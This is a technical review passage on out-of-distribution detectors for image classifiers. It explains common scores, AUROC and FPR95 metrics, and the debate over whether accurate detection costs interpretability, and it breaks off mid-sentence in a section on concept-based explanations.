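# Detection Performance and Interpretability in Out-of-Distribution Detectors

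## How OOD detectors work and what it means to interpret one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the same distribution as a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). An OOD detector usually works alongside a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes. When the detector flags an input, the classifier can abstain, or a person can check it. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and its findings may not carry over to text, speech or tables of data.

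Researchers have mostly worked on making OOD detectors accurate. In *Concept-based Explanations for Out-of-Distribution Detectors*, Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) noted that hardly anyone had tried to explain a detector's decisions, or to design a detector that needs no separate explanation. Views differ on whether accuracy and interpretability conflict. One view is that a detector must be opaque to be accurate. Another is that engineers can build the most accurate detector possible and explain it afterwards. A third is that they can build a detector from parts people can inspect and lose little or no accuracy.

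### Why a classifier needs a detector

A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" will give one of those answers for a photograph of an airplane, perhaps with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the airplane may happen to contain the features that separate cats from dogs. The network produces one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 across the known classes, which leaves no probability for "none of these".

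Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network for recognising handwritten digits. On average, the network assigned its top digit a probability of 91%. This probability was misleading as a measure of confidence, but ranking images by it was still fairly useful for detecting noise, because a real digit got a higher top probability than a noise image about nine times in ten.

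Detectors rely on the ranking. A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for an input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$x \text{ is } \begin{cases}\text{ID} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{OOD} & \text{if } S(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

Higher scores mean more ID-like inputs, though some papers reverse the sign. Developers typically set the threshold using ID data alone, for instance at the value that 95% of ID inputs reach. This lets them choose how many ID inputs the detector will wrongly flag, but not how many OOD inputs it will miss, because that depends on inputs nobody has collected yet.

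Choi and colleagues mention denied service and the labour of manual review as drawbacks of flagging an input. They argue that in fields such as medical imaging, people need to know why a system declined to answer as well as what it predicts.

### What counts as out of distribution

Inputs can change in two ways between training and use. Under semantic shift, new kinds of object appear, such as the airplane among cats and dogs. Under covariate shift, the objects are familiar but look different because of blur, noise, lighting or artistic style. By the usual convention, only semantic shift makes an input OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, counts a blurry dog as ID because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog.

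The convention doesn't match the literal meaning of "out of distribution", since blurry photographs come from a different distribution than sharp ones. Li and colleagues use the term more broadly, to cover both kinds of shift. By the usual convention, a detector makes an error when it flags the blurry dog but not when it flags an unknown animal. The person who receives the flag sees the same low score in both cases, and an explanation could help them tell the two apart.

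Researchers also divide OOD inputs by difficulty. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs barely resemble them. In the first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), near-OOD datasets differed from the training data only by semantic shift, while far-OOD datasets added an obvious change of style. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues still group by content, counting other everyday objects as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes, which makes closeness of meaning hard to judge, so they grouped its OOD datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them. That near-OOD inputs are harder is therefore an empirical finding on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it is true almost by definition. A few papers also apply "near" and "far" to covariate shift.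 *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) does so according to how much the input statistics change.

### Measuring detection

Suppose a detector gives four ID images the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD images the scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. Pairing every ID image with every OOD image makes 12 pairs. The first three ID images score higher than all three OOD images, so the detector orders those nine pairs correctly. The ID image at 0.4 scores higher than only the OOD image at 0.3, which adds one more correct pair. The AUROC is the fraction of pairs ordered correctly, which is 10/12, or about 0.83.

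AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct acceptances against the rate of wrong ones as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%. Because AUROC covers every threshold, it does not describe how the detector behaves at the threshold a user sets.

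FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only four ID images, the threshold has to accept all four to reach 95%, which puts it at 0.4. The OOD images at 0.6 and 0.5 then pass, so FPR95 is 2 out of 3, or 67%. That looks much worse than an AUROC of 0.83, though both are computed from the same seven scores. The ID image at 0.4 causes all of the error. Without it, AUROC would be 1.0 and FPR95 would be zero.

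FPR95 assumes that "positive" means ID, but Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD ones. On the toy scores, catching all three OOD images means flagging everything up to 0.6, including one of the four ID images, so FPR95 is 25% instead of 67%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

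Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD and the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Even if the detector catches every OOD input, it also flags about 50 ID inputs for each one. Reviewers will spend nearly all their time on false alarms, whatever the AUROC, and a reason attached to each flag would mainly help them dismiss those false alarms quickly.

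### Five standard scores

An image classifier transforms pixels through many layers into a list of numbers, the feature vector $h$, at its second-to-last (penultimate) layer. In ResNet-18, a common small network, $h$ has 512 entries. A final linear layer turns $h$ into logits, $\ell = W^\top h + b$, one for each of $C$ classes, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Five widely used scores are computed at different points in this pipeline. All five are post-hoc detectors, meaning engineers can add them to a trained classifier (the detector's backbone) without retraining it. Sevillano-García, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *STOOD-X Methodology*, observe that such detectors suit models that are already deployed or too expensive to retrain.

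**Maximum softmax probability (MSP)**, the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, uses only the final probabilities:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_c \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{\ell_j}}$$

**Energy** uses the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, took the logarithm of the softmax denominator. In their terms this is the negative energy, at the ordinary temperature setting of 1:

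$$S_{\text{energy}}(x)=\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}$$

A three-class example shows how maximum softmax probability and energy differ. One image produces the logits (4, 1, 1) and another produces (8, 5, 5). Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, which are the same for both images, so both get a maximum softmax probability of 0.909. Their energy scores are 4.1 and 8.1, so energy rates the second image as more ID-like. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on images of plant disease, notes that softmax "normalizes away absolute logit magnitude".

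Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. For the two images, that is 4 − 4.095 and 8 − 8.095, or −0.095 both times, so the subtraction removes the difference between them. They found the same pattern when a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 scored a CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number. The softmax scores were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Over six OOD datasets, switching from MSP to energy cut the average FPR95 from 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose by only one point, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and the AUROC fell on a dataset of textures.

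A user cannot tell from either score what in the image influenced it. An energy score of 4.1 might reflect an unknown animal, an odd background or a blurred lens.

**Mahalanobis distance** goes back one step further, to the feature vector. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class on the training data, and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for the spread of features around those means. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class:

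$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x)=-\min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. If one feature has variance 4 and another, uncorrelated with it, has variance 0.25, a deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance in the first case and 16 in the second. The method assumes that the classes form bell-shaped (Gaussian) clouds, all of the same shape.

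Lee and colleagues got their best results by adding two steps to the plain formula. They nudged each test image slightly in the direction that raises its score, and they combined scores from several layers using weights fitted on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD, these steps reduced the FPR95 from about 45% to under 4%, but they also made the procedure harder to follow.

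**k-nearest-neighbour (k-NN) distance** drops the Gaussian assumption. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on learned features and rejected it. Their detector scales every feature vector to length 1, giving $z = h/\lVert h\rVert_2$, stores these vectors for the whole training set, and measures how far a new input lies from its $k$-th closest stored neighbour $z_{(k)}$:

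$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x)=-\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert_2$$

The k-NN detector used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier, the average FPR95 was 29% for k-NN and 38% for Mahalanobis distance.

**ViM** (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) designed it around the information lost at each stage of the pipeline. Softmax discards the overall size of the logits, and the logits discard every part of the feature vector that the final layer multiplies by zero. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers altered images drastically while changing only that discarded part of the features. The images no longer resembled any training class, but the classifier's confidence stayed high.

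ViM recovers some of the lost information in steps. It first shifts the origin of the feature space so that the bias $b$ drops out. It then finds the few directions along which training features vary most, the principal subspace, and takes the part of the new feature vector lying outside them, the residual $r$. A constant $\alpha$, equal to the average largest logit divided by the average residual length on training data, puts the residual on the same scale as the logits. The scaled length $\alpha\lVert r\rVert_2$ then joins the list as the logit of an invented "OOD" class, and the softmax probability of that class measures how OOD the input is. Wang and colleagues show that this ranks inputs exactly as a simpler expression does, which with the sign turned so that higher means ID is

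$$S_{\text{ViM}}(x)=\log\sum_{c=1}^{C} e^{\ell_c}-\alpha\lVert r\rVert_2$$

ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for unusual features, called the scaled residual, and this penalty can reverse a ranking. If the image with logits (4, 1, 1) has a scaled residual of 1 and the image with logits (8, 5, 5) has one of 6, their ViM scores are 3.1 and 2.1. The second image is more ID-like by energy score but less ID-like by ViM.

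Using more information does not always improve detection. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, Zhang and colleagues measured a far-OOD AUROC of 92.7% for ViM and 85.2% for MSP, but a near-OOD AUROC of 72.1% for ViM and 76.0% for MSP. Many later detectors keep one of these scoring functions and clip or prune the network's activations before computing it.

Li and colleagues argue that neither feature-based nor logit-based scores measure whether an input comes from a new distribution. Feature-based scores measure whether its features lie far from the training features, and logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label fits. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and used dogs as the OOD inputs. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn features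 that separate dogs from cats. For larger networks trained on ImageNet, even a linear classifier fitted to features labeled as ID or OOD could not cleanly separate the harder datasets.

They conclude that the approach is misconceived, which seems too strong given far-OOD AUROCs above 90%. The scores are proxies that work much better for far-OOD inputs than for near-OOD ones. But the argument does imply a limit on what an explanation can tell a user. A perfect explanation of a Mahalanobis score would tell a user why the features were atypical, but if the network never learned the features that identify a dog, the explanation could not mention them.

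### Three senses of interpretability

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean, and asked them to define the term whenever they make that claim. Lipton distinguished transparency, an understanding of how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which gives useful information about a model's outputs without necessarily showing how the model works. Transparency has three levels. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, parameter and operation has an intuitive meaning. The third level, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these levels. Three senses of interpretability matter most for OOD detectors.

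An *interpretable rule* is a scoring procedure that a person can follow, even if the numbers it uses have no clear meaning. For example, nearest-neighbour distance finds the fiftieth-closest training image to a new image, measures the distance between them, and flags the new image if that distance is too large. Each step is easy to understand, but the rule falls short of Lipton's strictest standard because nobody would carry it out by hand over 50,000 stored images with 512 numbers each.

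*Interpretable features* are quantities used to compute the score that each stand for something a person can recognise, such as fur or wheels. Nearest-neighbour distance lacks these because its 512 coordinates have no names, and a user can do nothing with the fact that an image lies far away in coordinates 37 and 410. Lipton points out that decomposability fails whenever a model's inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered, however simple the model. Conversely, a deep network that takes in scores for "fur", "wheels" and "feathers" and returns a single number has interpretable features but no rule that anyone could follow.

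The logits used by MSP and energy are a borderline case of interpretable features. Each logit corresponds to a named training class, but a semantically shifted input belongs to none of those classes. A high "dolphin" logit on a picture of something else indicates that the picture resembles a dolphin in some way, but not in what way.

An *explained decision* is an account of why the detector accepted or flagged one particular input. It might be a heatmap over the image, a sentence, or a set of similar training images. Lipton lists showing similar examples, chosen as nearest neighbours in a network's feature space, among the standard post-hoc methods. A k-NN detector has already found these neighbours. Showing them lets the user compare the images but does not explain how they are alike or different. Sevillano-García and colleagues therefore show both the neighbours and the features that the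 input shares with them.

### Interpretable by construction, or explained afterwards

The explanation for a detector's decision can come from the detector's own calculation or from a separate method applied afterward. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the best-known argument for why this difference matters. A separate explanation cannot match the original model perfectly, because if it did, the explanation could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which ones.

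It is also not enough for an explanation to match a model's outputs. Rudin's example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data, so an explanation based on race could reproduce most of the model's predictions even though the model never used race. Such an explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model or detector actually computed.

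The problem carries over easily to OOD detection. Choi and colleagues extracted concepts to explain a detector's decisions on images classified as dolphins, including dolphin-like skin and the wavy surface of the sea. These two tend to occur together in photographs of dolphins, so an explanation based on the skin could match the decisions of a detector that relied on the water. The error would show up only in images with one but not the other, such as a dolphin in a bare tank or some other smooth grey animal at sea.

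Rudin's argument concerns high-stakes prediction in general, mostly from tables of meaningful variables, whereas an image detector starts from pixels. Lipton sees an advantage in explaining an opaque model afterwards, because the model stays the same and loses no predictive performance. He adds that such explanations can mislead, especially when their designers tune them to satisfy an audience.

"Post-hoc" can describe either a detector that engineers add to a finished classifier or an explanation that they add to a finished model or detector. A post-hoc detector can still supply its own explanations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance* (Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio, 2025), for example, takes a finished classifier and scores each input by its distance to counterfactuals, which are nearby points that the classifier assigns to other classes. It then uses the same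 counterfactuals to explain the detector's decision.

Building the explanation into the score explains only part of a detector's decision. When a k-NN detector flags an image and displays its neighbour, the display is faithful because the distance to that neighbour set the score. But the backbone network remains opaque, so the display does not explain why the network placed the two images so far apart.

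## The case that accurate detection costs interpretability

Some researchers treat the conflict between accurate detection and interpretability as a fact. For example, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) describes deep detectors as hard to interpret and traditional ones as potentially inaccurate on large datasets. The case for this view rests on a mathematical argument about lost information and on the history of how detectors improved. One experiment is also directly relevant because it scored the same networks on both explanation and detection.

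### The information-loss argument

Suppose an engineer replaces the feature vector $h$ with a list of interpretable features $g=\varphi(h)$, such as how furry an object looks and whether it has wheels. Any score $s$ that uses $g$ is also a score that uses $h$, because the engineer can start from $h$, apply $\varphi$ and carry on as before. The detectors available from $g$ are therefore a subset of those available from $h$, and the best member of a subset cannot beat the best member of the whole:

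$$\max_{s}\ \text{AUROC}\big(s(\varphi(h))\big)\ \le\ \max_{s}\ \text{AUROC}\big(s(h)\big)$$

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that the best detector ranks inputs by the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{ID}}(h)/p_{\text{OOD}}(h)$, which is how much more probable the features are under the ID distribution than under the OOD one. For any rate of wrongly accepted OOD inputs, no other score accepts more ID inputs. The best ROC curve from $g$ therefore never rises above the best curve from $h$. The curves coincide only if $\varphi$ never merges inputs with different likelihood ratios.

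Suppose furriness $u$ is normally distributed with mean 1 on ID images, mean 0 on OOD images, and standard deviation 1 on both. Ranking images by $u$ alone gives an AUROC of 76%. Suppose a second quantity $v$, which nobody can name, separates the groups equally well and independently of $u$. Ranking by $u+v$ gives 84%, so an engineer who uses only nameable features loses eight percentage points.

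The same reasoning applies to interpretable rules, since the rules a person can follow are a subset of all rules. It does not apply to an explanation added afterwards, because that does not change the detector's score. Such an explanation can still omit information that the detector used, and Choi and colleagues' "detection completeness" measures how well concepts can replace the full features.

The inequality holds for the best possible detectors, but developers can't build them because computing the likelihood ratio requires the OOD distribution, which they don't know. They use substitutes such as energy or distance, which can detect better when information is removed. For example, suppose that $v$ is pure noise, with the same average in both groups and a standard deviation of 3. The ideal detector would ignore $v$ and still score 76%. A detector that adds $u$ and $v$ scores 59%, and deleting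 $v$ raises its score to 76%.

Existing detectors already depend on this effect. A feature vector is a reduced version of an image, so by the same inequality the best possible detector would work from raw pixels. But *ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) points out that generative models that estimate an image's probability directly can give OOD images a high likelihood, and in practice often do worse than detectors built on classifiers.

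The inequality also requires $g$ to be a function of $h$. Li and colleagues' classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks never learned the features that identify a dog. If a separate network that recognises dogs supplied an interpretable feature that $h$ does not contain, the bound would not apply.

Restricting a detector to interpretable features can still reduce its accuracy. Deleting information helps only if most of it is noise for the detection task, and there is no general reason why the features people can name should be the informative ones. The loss in accuracy has to be measured by experiment.

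### Gains from steps with no human meaning

The second argument is that several methods from 2021 and 2022 greatly improved detection by altering a network's activations or weights in ways that correspond to nothing recognisable in an image.

**ReAct** replaces each penultimate-layer activation $h_i$ with $\min(h_i, c)$ before computing the logits. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found that the average activation was nearly the same for every unit on ID images but varied widely on OOD images, where a few units had very large values. Such values can inflate the logits and make the network overconfident. With $c$ at the 90th percentile of ID activations, which was 1.0 in this network, activations of 1.3 and 5 both become 1.0. Over four OOD datasets, capping at this threshold cut the average FPR95 of the energy score from 58.4% to 31.4% and raised its AUROC from 86.2%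 to 93.0%.

Capping cannot be undone, so ReAct is also a clear case of a detector that improves by losing information. But capping too low makes detection worse. Capping at the 65th percentile reduced the AUROC to 74.1%, well below the result with no cap, and capping at the 10th reduced it to 57.6%. Sun and colleagues chose the percentile using images of random noise as stand-ins for OOD data.

Sun and colleagues traced the large activations partly to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit using averages stored from the training data. Those averages are wrong for OOD images. When they recomputed the averages on a batch of OOD images, the activations looked normal, and the AUROC on iNaturalist, a set of species photographs, rose from 90.0% to 99.6%. ReAct reached 96.2% without such a batch. It also helped networks with other kinds of normalisation, so batch normalisation cannot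 be the only cause.

**DICE** (Sun and Li, 2021) measures each unit's average contribution to each class logit over the ID data, keeps the weights with the largest contributions, and sets the rest to zero. Sun and Li's explanation resembles the example with $v$: on OOD images, many units that hardly matter to a class add noise to its logit, and removing their contributions makes the scores less variable. On ImageNet, DICE reduced the energy score's FPR95 to 34.8%, and adding ReAct reduced it to 27.3%. The combination was slightly worse than ReAct alone on two datasets of scenes, and most of its advantage came from textures.

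**ASH**, introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), works on each image separately. It sets the smallest activations, often the lowest 90%, to zero and then treats the rest in one of three ways. For example, if the lower half of the activations (4, 3, 2, 1) is removed, ASH-P leaves the rest unchanged, giving (4, 3, 0, 0). ASH-B spreads the original total evenly over the remaining activations, giving (5, 5, 0, 0). ASH-S multiplies them by $e^{10/7}$, where 10 and 7 are the totals before and after pruning, giving about (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0). On the same ImageNet test, ASH-P had an FPR95 of 50.3%, while ASH-B and ASH-S were both just under 23%.

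Combining scores also improves detection. ViM subtracts a residual from the energy score, and Lee and colleagues weight the scores of several layers. *CORE* (2026) objects that methods such as ViM merge feature-based and logit-based quantities into one indivisible score, so nobody can isolate the cause of a failure. That seems too harsh on ViM, because an engineer can print its two terms separately, though neither term shows what in the image was unusual.

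These methods make a single decision harder to explain. Nobody can tell a user what a capped unit represents, or what in the image justifies multiplying by $e^{10/7}$. But the methods also simplify the calculation. At 90% pruning, an ImageNet score from ASH-S depends on about 205 active units instead of 2,048, which would help if people knew what each unit represented. The explanations from Sun and Li and from Djurisic and colleagues do not require the units to be uninterpretable. The developers were trying to improve benchmark results and did not test whether an interpretable step would have worked as well.

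Later work has also made the gains look less general. Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that pruning hurts detection and that scaling alone, a method known as SCALE, does better, according to *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026). *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) checked the assumptions behind SCALE and found that, on three of four benchmarks, pruning separated ID from OOD inputs better than scaling did over a broad range of settings. Scaling also failed on networks whose penultimate activations can be negative.

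Detection performance also depends on the backbone. ASH assumes that most activations are near zero, as is typical of the convolutional networks it was designed for. According to *CORE*, ASH's AUROC falls almost to chance on ImageNet with a vision transformer, a newer type of network whose features are spread more evenly. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added ASH-S and ReAct to nine existing scores on two convolutional networks. ASH-S made almost no difference on average, and ReAct increased the average error of all nine, though it helped some of them on datasets with many classes. This is not quite a fair test of ReAct, because the paper capped activations before the last max-pooling layer, and Sun and colleagues had found that capping works best at the penultimate layer.

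Some newer detectors recover information instead of discarding it. Networks usually average each feature over the whole image before the final layer, which hides how strongly the feature appeared at any one place. *Catalyst* (2026) and *DAVIS* (2026) add statistics such as each feature's maximum and spread to the calculation. These detectors fit the information-loss argument better than ReAct does, and the statistics they add mean no more to a person than the averages do.

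Opaque adjustments have produced large gains on particular networks and benchmarks, but it does not follow that the gains depended on opacity.

### Better heatmaps, worse detection

Chong, Cheung and colleagues ran the most direct experiment in *Toward Scalable and Unified Example-based Explanation and Outlier Detection* (2020). They trained an ordinary image classifier, the teacher, and then "student" networks to imitate it. A student classifies an image by comparing it with prototypes, which here are training images selected by the training procedure. Each class logit is a weighted sum of the image's similarities to the prototypes. The average of the highest similarities also serves as a detection score, because an image that resembles no prototype is probably OOD.

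The students differed in their "head", the part that compares an image with a prototype. The image and the prototype each reach the head as a grid of features, with one set of features for each region of the picture.

- The pooling head (Head I) averages over the grid and then compares the two averages.
- The matching head (Head II-B) finds, for each region of the image, the most similar region of the prototype.
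- The attention head (Head III-B) does the same matching but gives more weight to regions that match well.

Chong and colleagues also tried variants of the last two. Every student can show a user the nearest prototypes and heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to the similarity. To test the heatmaps, they destroyed regions of an image in order of supposed importance and tracked the logit of the predicted class. A steep fall means the heatmap marked regions the network used.

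On LSUN, a dataset of ten kinds of scene such as classrooms and towers, the attention head had the best heatmaps, and the pooling head's were worse than the teacher's. But the pooling head was better at detection when the OOD images were flowers. Using the 20 most similar prototypes, it reached an AUROC of 0.993, against 0.906 for the attention head. The attention head was the best classifier, at 83.5% against 82.9% for the pooling head and 80.1% for the teacher, so poor training in general cannot explain its weaker detection.

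Chong and colleagues made two more kinds of outlier from test images, one by drawing random strokes on them and the other by altering their colours. They repeated these tests on PCam, a set of tissue images with and without tumours, and on 50 classes from Stanford Cars. The table gives the AUROC for each combination, using 20 prototypes for the students and maximum softmax probability for the teacher.

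| Training data | Outliers | Pooling head | Matching head | Attention head | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSUN | Flowers | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.906 | 0.934 |
| LSUN | Strokes | 0.692 | 0.765 | 0.702 | 0.677 |
| LSUN | Altered colour | 0.852 | 0.790 | 0.707 | 0.690 |
| PCam | Strokes | 0.574 | 0.661 | 0.631 | 0.527 |
| PCam | Altered colour | 0.358 | 0.394 | 0.249 | 0.326 |
| Stanford Cars | Strokes | 0.808 | 0.799 | 0.661 | 0.760 |
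| Stanford Cars | Altered colour | 0.859 | 0.782 | 0.931 | 0.789 |

On LSUN, the results for altered colours repeat the pattern seen with the flowers, but the results for strokes do not. On strokes, the attention head slightly beat the pooling head, and the matching head beat both. On PCam, the pooling head had poor heatmaps and was also the worst of the three at detecting strokes, which is the opposite of a trade-off. All three heads scored below chance on PCam's altered colours, meaning they rated the altered images as more ID-like than the real ones. Using every prototype instead of 20 raised the scores of the pooling and matching heads to about 0.82 but left the attention head at 0.224. The Stanford Cars results do not cover heatmap quality, which Chong and colleagues tested only on LSUN and PCam.

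The choice of 20 prototypes also affects the main result. With all the prototypes, the attention head outperformed the pooling head on flowers, 0.909 to 0.739. The pooling head still scores higher when each head uses its best setting, but its lead depends on the number of prototypes, which a developer would have to choose without OOD data.

Chong and colleagues think the attention head handles outliers less well because it is more complex and overfits the training data. They also removed the least important 30% of the prototypes, along with the associated neurons, retrained briefly, and measured classification and detection again. On LSUN with 20 prototypes, the attention head's detection score rose from 0.906 to 0.948 on flowers, from 0.702 to 0.754 on strokes and from 0.707 to 0.780 on altered colours, while its classification accuracy barely changed. They attribute the improvement to the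 smaller network overfitting less. If overfitting is the cause, the trade-off is partly a training problem that engineers could fix. However, they did not measure the heatmaps again after pruning, so it is unknown whether the attention head's heatmaps kept their advantage.

Other results don't fit this explanation. Pruning did not help the attention head on PCam. On Stanford Cars, the attention head overfitted so badly that it classified only 60.6% of images correctly, against 72.1% for the pooling head. Yet it was the best of the three at detecting altered colours. A variant with a second attention map (Head III-C) is at least as complex as the attention head, and it reached 0.972 on flowers. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity either, because the variant's detection score uses the best-matching region, while the attention head's score averages over regions.

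Chong and colleagues also suggest a simpler account, in which different heads preserve different evidence. Averaging over the whole picture keeps its overall statistics, which are very different for flowers and for altered colours, but it can lose a few thin strokes. It also blurs the heatmap. On this account, explanation and detection conflict when the useful evidence is global but the explanation has to be local, not when both are local.

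Two features of the design limit what we can conclude from the experiment about OOD detectors. First, the heatmap test measured how well a heatmap explains the predicted class, but a user who receives a flag wants to know why the image was unusual. Second, only the flowers count as OOD data by the usual convention, because strokes and altered colours are covariate shifts. The flowers are far-OOD, so the experiment did not test near-OOD detection.

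Using prototypes did not obviously worsen the students' detection performance. In every row of the table, at least one student beat the teacher. The teacher's softmax score is a weak baseline, though, and the comparison did not include energy, k-NN distance or ViM. Generalized ODIN, a more elaborate detector with no prototypes, did marginally better on the flowers, at 0.995.

### Rudin's objection

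Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Rudin criticises a diagram from a US defence research programme that plots accuracy against explainability as a smooth downward curve, which has no units on either axis and is not based on data. Rudin also argues that belief in the trade-off discourages people from trying to build interpretable models, so the belief can appear to confirm itself. The same may have happened in OOD detection, where researchers have rarely tried to build such models.

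The positive argument relies on the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large set guarantees this. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a dataset for predicting loan defaults. Boosted trees classified 72.3% of cases correctly, an eight-layer neural network 72.2%, and an interpretable additive model 73.8%. A decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%.

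Noise is one reason why so many models perform about equally well. Nobody can predict with certainty who will repay a loan, and a complex model tends to fit random variation in its training data. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) describes how noisy labels make models generalise worse, analysts notice and switch to simpler models, and a larger share of those models turn out to be nearly as good as the best.

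Image recognition lacks this kind of noise, as Rudin (2025) says in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, and complex neural networks dominate such problems. For vision, Rudin's earlier paper relies instead on evidence from prototype networks that classify about as accurately as the opaque networks they came from.

The Rashomon argument requires a way to tell which models are good, which makes it even harder to extend from loan default to OOD detection. A lender has records of who repaid, but the designer of an OOD detector typically has only ID data. On that data, any two detectors look equally good once their thresholds are set to accept 95% of it, even if one catches nearly every OOD input and the other almost none. The set of apparently good detectors is enormous and certainly contains simple ones, but being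 in that set is no evidence that a detector can detect OOD inputs.

The missing labels also keep noise from leading analysts to simpler models. Li and colleagues found that ID and OOD features overlap on the harder datasets, so the features alone do not determine whether an input is ID or OOD, which is some noise in the relevant sense. But analysts move to simpler models because they see their complex ones fail on held-out examples, and here they have no held-out OOD examples.

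In a small comparison within Chong and colleagues' results, an interpretable model classified slightly better than an opaque one but was worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The interpretable model was ProtoPNet, the type of prototype network that Rudin recommends, and the opaque one was the teacher. On LSUN, ProtoPNet classified 82.5% of images correctly, against the teacher's 80.1%. With maximum softmax probability as the score for both, its AUROC on the flowers was 0.847, against the teacher's 0.934. The gap was smaller on strokes and altered colours, and a score based on prototype similarity might have closed it.

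Rudin and colleagues say that simple models should do well on noise-free data when the classes lie far apart, because almost any method can separate them, as with handwritten digits. Far-OOD detection looks similar, since all six student heads scored above 0.9 on the flowers. An interpretable detector therefore has a good chance of matching an opaque one on far-OOD inputs, but there is less reason to expect this on near-OOD inputs, where the groups overlap.

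They also accept that approximating a fixed model is likely to involve a trade-off. The model's outputs contain no noise, so a simpler function will probably fail to reproduce some of them. An engineer who rewrites a finished detector's score in terms of a few named concepts will therefore probably lose either accuracy or simplicity. Designing an interpretable detector from scratch only partly avoids the problem, because most such detectors still take their features from a fixed backbone.

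## The case for explaining an accurate detector afterwards

An explanation added afterwards does not change a detector's scores, so engineers could choose whichever detector performs best and still explain its decisions. However, Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong in some cases. Choi and colleagues devised a way to measure part of this error. They make a detector work from concepts alone and check how much of its performance remains. Other researchers alter a flagged image until the detector accepts it, then show the user what changed.

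### Running the detector on concepts

Choi and colleagues split a trained classifier at an inner layer. The first part, $\phi$, turns an image $x$ into features, and the second part, $h$, turns those features into class probabilities. The features form a grid, with one list of numbers for each patch of the image.

The first step is to project the features onto concepts. Each concept is a direction in feature space, given by a vector $c_i$ of length 1, and a patch's concept score is the inner product of its features with that vector. For example, a patch with features (3, 4) scores 5 on the concept (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way, and 0 on the concept (0.8, −0.6), which lies at right angles to it. With the concepts as columns of a matrix $C$, the concept scores are

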